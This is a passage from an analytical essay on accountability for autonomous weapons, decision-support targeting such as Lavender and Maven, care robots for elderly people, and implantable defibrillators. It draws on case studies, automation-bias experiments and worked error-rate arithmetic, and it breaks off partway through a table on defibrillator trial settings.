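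People have trouble with these judgements too. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, then killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The crew were in no danger and had hours to reconsider, but the Americans mistook water containers for explosives. Arkin warns of this tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, and cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a person, unlike a machine limited to pictures, can telephone the aid worker's employer and ask what he is carrying.

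### What 95 per cent accuracy means in a crowd

Suppose a drone's software correctly labels 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians. It scans 1,000 people in a market, of whom 20 are combatants. It correctly labels 19 of the 20 but also labels 49 of the 980 civilians as combatants. If the drone attacks everyone it labels a combatant, 72 per cent of its targets will be civilians.

The result depends on how many of the people in view are combatants, which statisticians call the base rate. If that fraction is *p*, the probability that someone labelled a combatant really is one is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). The same software therefore performs very differently in different places:

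| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants labelled as such | Civilians labelled as combatants | Share of those labelled who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

A more cautious setting helps. If the designers adjust the software so that it mislabels only one civilian in 200, but as a result recognises only 60 per cent of combatants, it labels 12 combatants and about five civilians in the market as targets. Civilians still make up 29 per cent of its targets, and eight combatants escape. Arkin is right that a machine need not fire on them, but its commander may not want to let them escape.

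A second look helps more, provided its mistakes are independent of those in the first. Requiring two positive results would then flag about 18 combatants and two or three civilians. But if the software mistook a man's hoe for a rifle the first time, it will probably do so again a second later.

The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is 95 per cent accurate, so it does not show that machines are worse. But it means a buyer can learn little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without knowing who was in the test. Arkin's ethical governor could therefore approve unlawful attacks in a market if the software had calculated its certainty from pictures of a front line.

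### The same mistake across a fleet

Soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and temper, so they make different mistakes, whereas drones with the same software may all make the same one. Suppose 500 drones each meet one civilian carrying a long metal pipe. If each drone independently has a 2 per cent chance of taking the pipe for a weapon, they will kill ten people on average and almost never more than 20. If there is instead a 2 per cent chance that the shared software takes every such pipe for a weapon, the average is still ten, but the drones will kill either all 500 civilians or none.

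A short trial could easily miss a flaw of this kind. If nobody in the trial carries a pipe, the software will appear safe no matter how many drones the testers fly. The flaw may also last longer in battle than in testing, because drones that explode on impact and have no data link send back little evidence of what they hit. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet, and another shot down an American jet less than two weeks later.

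Once someone finds a mistake in shared software, engineers can correct every drone with one update, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers a few at a time, and some will forget. Human errors can also spread, since an unlawful order or a brutal commander may affect a whole unit. But some soldiers notice that something is wrong and stop.

### What would settle the question

The available evidence does not show whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than remote operators. They could probably do as well as people against targets that few civilian objects resemble, such as military radars. This is least plausible for individual fighters among civilians, because fighters are a small share of the people present and whether someone may lawfully be attacked depends on what they are doing.

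Armies could test this without letting a machine kill anyone. They could run targeting software on video from remotely operated drones and record what it would have attacked. Investigators who did not know the software's choices would then establish who the people in the video were, and compare the software's mistakes with the pilots'. Trials with actors could add cases that are rare in the recordings, such as feigned surrender, and an opposing team could invent its own tricks.

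A test comparing the software with human pilots would have to be large. If pilots wrongly attack civilians in 2 per cent of strikes and the software would do so in 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 cases of each to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. They would also need separate results for each kind of place, because good results over trenches are weak evidence of how the software would perform over towns.

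OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of footage by the end of 2024, according to its founder. The Russian army presumably has a large archive too, and manufacturers and the Pentagon hold their own test results. UN monitors know much more about the victims, but usually cannot tell from wreckage whether a person or software chose the target. To calculate a rate of civilian harm, they would need each army to disclose how many drones it launched in each mode, who or what selected the targets, and what the drones hit. An army has little reason to publish this during a war, because the enemy could use it to fool the drones and prosecutors could use it to charge the officers who sent them.

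## Whether a human who approves a strike really decides it

A person who has to approve every strike may catch the machine's mistakes, and investigators can ask him afterwards why he fired. Most proposals for keeping a human in the loop depend on these benefits, but requiring human approval guarantees neither. People sometimes approve whatever a computer suggests, and armed forces sometimes punish nobody for a wrongful attack even when people made every decision.

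### Experiments on taking a computer's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten test rounds, with some of its features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

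Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. But these figures include people who were right to switch, so they measure reliance rather than error. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

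Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. Those percentages cover all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

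Cadets also, sensibly, switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training. The study is encouraging about military education, but it can't show that education made the difference, because the cadets took the test three years after the public did. The cadets were also students identifying pictures, with no lives at stake.

The finding on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Cadets reportedly rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about the same as the public. But that percentage covers 516 rounds, and the cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds in total, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

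Better software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and an alert officer catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. An improved version makes only ten, but the officer has rarely seen it fail and catches two, so eight get through. The arrangement is safer, even though the officer has almost stopped being a check on the system.

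### The Patriot crews in 2003

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

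A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The firing crew had been trained mainly to recognise threats in general, not to spot false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

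The crew were in the loop, but they had little basis for questioning the computer. The symbol and the missing reply both indicated an enemy. Another minute would have helped only if they had known how to use it, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's reconstruction, superiors had told the crew to ready its launchers but had not ordered it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

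In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended that operators be more involved and have more control. Allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in the war, while the Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so even a very rare misidentification could kill friendly airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame a combination of human and machine failures, made worse by the army's habit of relying on the automatic settings.

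### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

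If officers spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only the target's sex, their approval was nearly worthless. Suppose 10 of every 100 names are wrong and all 10 belong to men. Checking the target's sex would catch none of these errors. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably incorrect. Drawing on later *Washington Post* reporting, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

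The review time therefore remains an allegation. But their explanation would not make the targeting more accurate. If commanders accept weak evidence that someone is a militant, an analyst who carefully checks every name against that standard will still approve attacks on the wrong people. The most important decision is then the commanders' choice of standard, which they may have made weeks earlier.

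### Who paid for Kunduz and Kabul

If a human at the trigger ensured accountability, people would be punished for wrongful attacks in which humans made every decision. In October 2015 an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for another building, which the Taliban had seized.

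The aircraft's targeting system had first pointed the crew to an empty field, so they picked a nearby building that matched the description they had heard over the radio. When the system later pointed to the correct building, they stayed with their choice. They radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the same coordinates on its list of places not to attack, but nobody there noticed the match. A simple program that checked the coordinates against the list could have prevented the attack.

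In 2016 the US military announced that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties ranged from counselling and retraining to removal from command. None faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

A US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed an aid worker and nine of his family. The air force's inspector general found mistakes and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new facts to an existing belief, but no violation of the law. That December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody, so nobody received even a reprimand.

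So having a human fire the weapon does not ensure that anyone is punished for a wrongful death. It may still help, because investigators could ask both crews what they had seen and believed, and the military published an account of each attack. Nobody has yet compared these cases with a public inquiry into civilians killed by an autonomous weapon, so they cannot show that having a human fire makes no difference.

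### The school in Minab

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a harder case because AI software helped people plan the campaign. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school during lessons. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives the death toll as 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other reports put the number of children at 123 or more, and Iranian officials gave higher totals in March.

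There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the Minab school strike. Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told the House of Representatives that the impact was linked to an American attack. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

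The building was clearly a school. It stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

The reasons for the mistake are less certain. The fullest account is in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which cites unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They said the site was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

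According to the officials, the government's demand for an overwhelming first strike left little time to check targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in 24 hours. Planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data. It cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, though the officials did not know why. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams of such specialists, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners had not involved that team.

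Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that rechecks intelligence for reasons to reject a target. Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) cites a CNN report that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated data. If they did, the commanders had less excuse than staff who merely trusted the software.

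The error was in the records before anyone loaded them into Maven, and nothing in the officials' account suggests that AI mistook a school for a barracks. If the officials are right, some staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that the records were sound. Psychologists call this an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure it because every participant who had a chance to reconsider had received explicit advice.

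Minab also shows why adding reviewers may not help. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all traditionally take part in approving a target. Each can approve it in good faith if he assumes that someone else, or the software, has checked that the database entry for the building is still correct.

In March, the Pentagon opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Officials said it had been almost complete for months by September. But Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report was still unpublished in late November. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report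 to a committee within 30 days of finishing it, which gives the Pentagon a reason to keep calling the investigation unfinished.

The UN-backed mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It classified the strike as the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the finding. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, in Hindustan Times, notes that the mission's report is not binding, and no court has ruled on the strike. In November an Iranian court held its first hearing on the families' claim for compensation, but the court has little power to make the United States pay.

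Donald Trump told reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell which mistakes he meant or who made them.

### Blame for the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that a human in the loop may be blamed for an automated system's failure even if they had little control over it. She calls the person closest to the system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it.

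One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably assumed it was closed, and early accounts stressed their mistakes. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber criminally, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame because she was watching her phone, though Uber's engineers had designed a system that relied on a bored person staying alert.

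Elish studied individual accidents, which show how an operator can get too much of the blame but not how often this happens. The military cases fit her account only partly. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss looked beyond the crew to the computer's criteria, the training and the army's procedures. Those disciplined after Kunduz included a general, while nobody was disciplined after Kabul. When armies investigate themselves, they may be more likely to blame nobody than to blame the operator.

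Her warning applies most directly to proposals that would add a human without giving him the means to judge. If an army requires an officer to approve 60 targets in two minutes, he cannot prevent many mistakes, but he will be on record as having approved every target.

### Whom the public blames

In a 2024 study, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested public reactions to the case at the centre of Sparrow's argument, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. People in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to punish a machine, so on his view these people directed some of their blame at something that could not deserve it.

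An earlier experiment, conducted by James Walsh in 2015, was more reassuring. Americans still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, and they also held its designers and programmers responsible. The results do not directly contradict each other, because people can blame a general less than usual and still blame him.

Research on driverless cars offers some support for Elish. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blamed a human driver more than an automated one when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. If that carries over to weapons, an operator who approves a machine's bad recommendation may get more than his share of the blame.

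Whom the public blames matters because governments respond to public anger, even though the public can be wrong about who deserves blame. If voters blame the software for a massacre, a defence minister has less reason to ask who bought, tested and deployed it.

### What the cases imply for theories of responsibility

Sparrow could reply that someone in the Kabul case could fairly be held responsible and the army chose not to punish him, which is an injustice but not a responsibility gap. This reply answers the case in principle, but it weakens his practical argument for human control, because the victims' relatives may be no better off.

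Matthias holds that people are responsible for an act only if they control it and know what they are doing. The operators who shot down the Tornado had control, since they fired the missile, but they did not know what they were firing at and had only a minute to find out. Requiring a human to approve each shot would therefore not have met his conditions. Simpson and Müller should similarly apply their tolerance for error to the weapon and its operators together, because testing the software alone does not show how many of its mistakes the operators will catch.

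Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between blame and explanation holds up well. The Kabul inquiry explained the strike without blaming anyone for it. The government has published no official explanation for the families at Minab, even though people were involved at every stage. Champagne and Tonkens would want a senior official to have agreed beforehand to be punished, but the same government would have to carry out the punishment.

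Himmelreich's account gains the most support from these cases. On his view, responsibility lies with the people who controlled the risk, who often rank far above the person who gave the final approval. In the Patriot cases, they include those who set the computer's criteria and trained the crews. If the officials' account of Minab is right, they include whoever demanded so many targets so quickly, and Hegseth for cutting the staff who might have checked them. This view also avoids the problem Elish describes of blaming the nearest operator.

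These senior people are harder to hold criminally liable. Command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime, and an honest mistake may not be one. The UN-backed mission's finding that the Minab failure went beyond negligence would matter only if a court with jurisdiction accepted it. Under Crootof's war torts, the families would only have to prove that an American missile killed their children, and they already have strong evidence that one did. They would not have to prove what any officer knew or how far anyone relied on Maven.

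## Robots that make decisions in elder care

Care homes and armies are both short of people for jobs that injure workers. Supporters of care robots argue, much as Strawser does about drones, that a machine should take over hard or harmful work if it can do it as well as a person. Critics of care robots and critics of military robots both worry about what happens when people are no longer there, and some people criticize both. Sparrow wrote against care robots with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, a year before he published "Killer Robots". In 2009 he and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, another critic of care robots, helped found a committee that calls for limits on military robots.

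### Relief for workers, independence for residents

In Japan, people aged 65 and over made up 29.3 per cent of the population in 2024, and official estimates put the shortage of care workers at 570,000 by 2040 (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, 2026). Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, 63 yen more than the average minimum wage. In a government survey, 14.3 per cent of those who had left the job blamed lower back pain. A robot that lifts residents from bed to wheelchair could reduce the strain on workers' backs and perhaps keep some of them in the job.

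Robots could also make old people less dependent on busy staff. *Granny and the robots*, by Noel and Amanda Sharkey, retells a woman's account of visiting her husband in a British hospital, where he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she complained, a nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. The Sharkeys suggest that a robot wheelchair he could summon might prevent such humiliations. At home, a robot could remind people of their routines and call for help after a fall, as the European research project ACCOMPANY proposed in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*. Sparrow, in *Robots in aged care*, grants that staying in one's own home for longer is an attractive idea.

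### Lost company and false affection

Sparrow and Sparrow accept a machine that helps a nurse turn a bedridden patient, provided the home does not then cut staff or their hours (*In the hands of machines*, 2006). They doubt that homes will meet this condition. Staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian homes for the frailest residents, so managers had a strong reason to replace staff. Many residents' only regular company is the people who wash them and clean their rooms. Even a good cleaning robot could therefore leave these residents worse off.

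Sparrow and Sparrow also think robots could reduce residents' control over their lives. When a resident tells a cleaner where to put a chair, another person takes her wishes seriously. A robot might put the chair in the same place, but they think she would not experience this as the same kind of respect. The hospital story shows that human carers can be disrespectful too. Sparrow replies that people recognise this disrespect as a moral failing.

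Sparrow and Sparrow object most strongly to robots as companions. They argue that a person who feels loved by a robot is deluded, because a robot cannot care about anyone, and that encouraging the delusion is wrong even if it makes her happy. They propose putting the matter to a representative group of old people, who would have time to question both roboticists and critics. The group would compare robots with realistic alternatives, such as more expensive human care, rather than with no care at all.

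The Sharkeys have six concerns, but they reject a general ban because it would sacrifice the benefits. They suggest ways to meet each concern:

| Concern | What could make a robot acceptable |
|---|---|
| Less human contact | Limits on how long a person may be alone with a robot |
| Feeling like an object, with no control | The robot asks permission before it touches or moves anyone |
| Loss of privacy | The robot asks before it starts monitoring and shows when it is doing so |
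| Loss of liberty | Designers fit the system to the person, who can override it |
| Deception and being treated like a child | Robot pets give people something to talk about with each other, without pretending to be alive |
| How far a robot should obey a confused person | The person's control depends on her state of mind, perhaps after something like a driving test |

They also want controlled studies and consultation with old people before anyone writes the rules. They disagree with Sparrow and Sparrow mainly about deception, since they think people can enjoy a robot pet while knowing it is a machine.

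### Whether robots replaced staff in Japan

Comparing nursing homes that have robots with homes that don't isn't enough to show whether robots replace care workers. Homes that are badly short of staff may be more likely to buy robots, which would make it look as if the robots drove workers away. Eggleston and colleagues addressed this problem using a 2017 survey of hundreds of Japanese nursing homes and differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures paid for part of each robot, typically half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and they planned to subsidise different numbers of robots. Individual homes did not set those plans, so if homes in prefectures with more generous plans had more robots and also more staff, the robots probably caused the increase in staff.

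Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots made it easier for nursing homes to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. In an earlier version of the study, all of the increase was among non-regular employees, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). In that version, they also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, which they took as consistent with a lighter workload.

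In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) followed homes over time and again found that employment and retention rose as homes adopted robots. Care workers spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch. But Lee and colleagues also found more falls in homes with mobility robots, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more.

This is good evidence that robots need not replace staff, but it is a poor test of Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction, because they worried about managers who were free to cut staff for profit. The Japanese homes were non-profit by law, charged regulated prices and had to keep a minimum ratio of staff to residents. An Australian company might have bought the same robots and dismissed the cleaners. Staff numbers also do not show how many minutes a day each resident spends with another person.

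### The robot seal and the stuffed seal

PARO is a furry robot modelled on a baby harp seal. It moves and makes noises when people stroke it or talk to it. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested it in a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned nine homes to PARO, ten to the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine to usual care. Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes alone with their seal three times a week for ten weeks. Researchers filmed them and measured how long they showed interest, pleasure or agitation.

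Residents looked at PARO, the working robot, more than at the stuffed seal, by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They also talked more with PARO present, by 0.29. Compared with usual care, PARO increased pleasure and reduced agitation in the films, but only by 0.20 and 0.12 standard deviations, and it did not clearly do better than the stuffed seal on either measure. Staff ratings of residents' agitation over the previous fortnight showed no significant difference between any of the groups.

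So most of the emotional benefit may come from having something soft to hold. The trial also could not show whether residents would have been happier with a visitor, the comparison the Sharkeys wanted. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) did compare the seal with people in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, giving 45 hospital patients two one-hour sessions with PARO and 42 others sessions with a research assistant. A trial that small could easily miss a moderate difference between a robot and a human companion.

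The 2023 review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes work in which residents with milder dementia gained more from PARO than those with severe dementia. The milder group is presumably less likely to mistake PARO for an animal, so the finding suggests that the comfort it gives does not depend on deception. But people with severe dementia may be harder to comfort by any means.

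### When to remind and when to call a nurse

Unlike PARO, the small humanoid robot Nao can make important decisions for a patient. Computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed it to bring the patient his medicine, remind him to take it, and email an overseer, usually a doctor, if he keeps refusing. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, explains that the robot balances three duties: to help the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect his right to decide for himself.

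The doctor tells the robot when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the most good the medicine could do and how soon the patient would lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to calculate how well each possible action would fulfil each duty, and it recalculates as time passes.

The Andersons gave a learning program examples on which ethicists agreed, and it produced a rule for trading the duties off that fitted them all. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* scores preventing harm and respecting autonomy from −1 to +1, and benefit from −2 to +2. The robot compares the scores for notifying someone with those for accepting the patient's refusal. It notifies someone if doing so scores at least one point higher on preventing harm or at least three points higher on benefit.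 It can also notify someone for smaller gains, but only if this lowers the patient's autonomy score by no more than one point.

Suppose a resident refuses three different medicines. Calling a nurse scores −1 for autonomy and accepting the refusal scores +1, a difference of −2 each time. With invented scores for the other duties, the rule gives these results:

| Medicine refused | Gain in preventing harm from calling a nurse | Gain in benefit | What the robot does |
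|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill | 0 | 2 | Accepts the refusal |
| Drug that would greatly improve his sleep | 0 | 4 | Calls the nurse |
| Painkiller, with severe pain about to return | 2 | 2 | Calls the nurse |

The robot's decision about a single drug can change over time. In the Andersons' example, a resident is busy talking when the robot brings a medicine that keeps him comfortable, and he says he will take it later. Little is at stake yet, so the robot leaves him alone. It comes back when he will soon be in pain. He ignores it, so it explains the problem, and when he still doesn't answer, it fetches a nurse.

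Like Arkin's ethical governor, the medication robot depends on numbers that people gave it, but it looks for the best action instead of only blocking bad ones. It never forces anyone to swallow a pill, and the nurse still decides what to do about a refusal. Calling her too early embarrasses the resident, but calling too late is worse. If a doctor enters twelve hours as the time before a missed dose causes harm, and the harm actually develops in four, the robot will wait far too long to call the nurse.

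For a later robot with six possible actions, Anderson and Anderson (2017) counted a warning as one point against a resident's autonomy and notifying staff as two. That seems right, since most adults would rather be nagged than reported. But the medication rule assumes that the patient is a competent adult, and many people in care homes are not.

### Blocking the stove or the door

A robot could stand in the way of a woman with dementia who is walking towards a lit gas stove. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey agree that it would be hard to object if a robot stopped someone from walking into heavy traffic, but they doubt that a robot can recognise when stepping in is so clearly justified. For example, a carer who sees a woman open a drawer of kitchen knives may have to restrain her if she is suicidal, but should not even warn her if she has mild dementia and is making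 a sandwich.

If the woman goes to the stove ten times a day and is in real danger once in 90 days, the robot has to judge 899 safe approaches and one dangerous one. If it is wrong about 5 per cent of the safe ones, it will stop her needlessly about 45 times to prevent one accident. That might be acceptable if the robot only turns off the gas and she can turn it back on, but it is much harder to accept if the robot holds her by the arm, which could frighten her or knock her over.

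*Granny and the robots* describes a gentler system, which engineers built into the flat of a man with dementia after consulting his daughter and care workers. It turned off the cooker and taps if he left them running, but he could override it. When he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, it alerted staff in the building. The man slept better and had fewer problems with incontinence. The study covered only him and had no comparison group, but the design is sensible because the machine tried to persuade him and left any decision to restrain him to a person.

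The design works only if someone can get there in time. If the man lives beside a main road and the nearest carer is twenty minutes away, an alert may not save him, and the alternative is a locked door. The Sharkeys warn that letting a robot confine someone could amount to "imprisonment in the home without trial". Carers are already allowed to restrict some people's liberty, but the law sets procedures for deciding when. His doctor and family could use these to decide whether the door should lock at night, and review the decision as his condition changes. The robot would then enforce their decision rather than make its own, though the lock would still have to open in a fire.

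The Andersons would probably agree, because they think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. But without robots, overstretched staff may also restrain people. Lee and colleagues found that Japanese care homes with robots used restraints less. A possible reason is that bedside monitors alert staff when someone is getting up, so they can help instead of keeping the person in bed. The study shows only an association, but it suggests that the most useful robots for protecting confused people may be those that call a human.

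### Who answers when a care robot fails to act

Neglect means failing to do something for a person one has a duty to look after. *Machine ethics in care* argues that a care robot is a moral agent only in a functional sense and cannot bear responsibility, so the duty must belong to people. A care home accepts that duty when it takes in a resident and keeps it after buying a robot.

Suppose a resident refuses her heart tablets one evening and is in hospital by morning. If the doctor entered the wrong time limit, the doctor bears much of the blame. If the robot sent an email and the manager had put nobody on duty to read it, the manager is to blame. The software may instead have mistaken a tablet hidden in a napkin for one she had swallowed. If the manufacturer knew of this flaw and did not disclose it, it should be held responsible for the harm. In many countries, the maker of a defective product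 has to pay compensation even if it was not negligent.

Suppose a manager replaces two of three night nurses with robots, and the remaining nurse receives forty alerts in an hour. She has little chance of finding the one that matters. If she misses it and a resident is harmed, Elish's work on accidents suggests that she is the person most likely to be blamed. On Himmelreich's account, the manager should answer for the harm because he controlled the risk.

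A resident can also suffer neglect while the robot works perfectly, for example if it delivers every tablet on time to a woman who has not spoken to another person for a week. The Sharkeys imagine her family saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". They complained that old people lacked the protection that laws against neglect might give children. Since 2015, it has been a crime in England and Wales for care workers to wilfully neglect an adult in their care, and care companies can be guilty too. But it would be hard to convict a carer of wilful neglect if he sincerely believed the robot was looking after her. A legal limit on the hours a resident may spend with only a robot for company would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could check the home's records without having to prove what anyone believed.

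## Machines that make decisions in medicine

Some medical machines treat or diagnose people without a human approving each decision. A care robot facing a serious decision can usually call a nurse, but some of these machines treat patients who would die before anyone answered, and others work in clinics that have no specialist to call.

### When a defibrillator shocks a heart

An implantable defibrillator is a small device placed under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire running into the heart. Surgeons first implanted one in a patient in 1980. Its main purpose is to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient faints within seconds and may die within minutes, which leaves no time for a doctor to review the device's decision to deliver a shock.

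The device first measures how fast the heart is beating from the gap between beats. A gap of 300 milliseconds, for example, means a rate of 200 beats a minute. A cardiologist chooses the rate at which the device responds and how long the fast rhythm must last. The device can also check whether the rhythm is dangerous by comparing the timing of the upper and lower chambers, and the shape of each beat's electrical signal with that of a stored normal beat. If the rhythm still seems dangerous, the device may try a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless, before giving a shock.

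An implantable defibrillator can miss a deadly heart rhythm or treat a harmless one. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a patient whose heart had once gone into a dangerous rhythm at about 160 beats a minute, so the device was set to respond at that rate. Later the patient had atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers that is rarely an immediate threat to life. It drove the heart just as fast, both of the device's checks misread the rhythm, and the device gave a shock.

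Unnecessary shocks from an implanted defibrillator are painful and may do lasting harm. In one group of patients, those who received them had twice the risk of death, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. But failing hearts also race more often, so some of those patients may have been more likely to die even without the shocks.

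Cardiologists used to set the devices to respond early because they feared missing a deadly rhythm. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that practice in a trial they published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years:

| Setting | When the device responded | Patients treated unnecessarily | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 6.6% |
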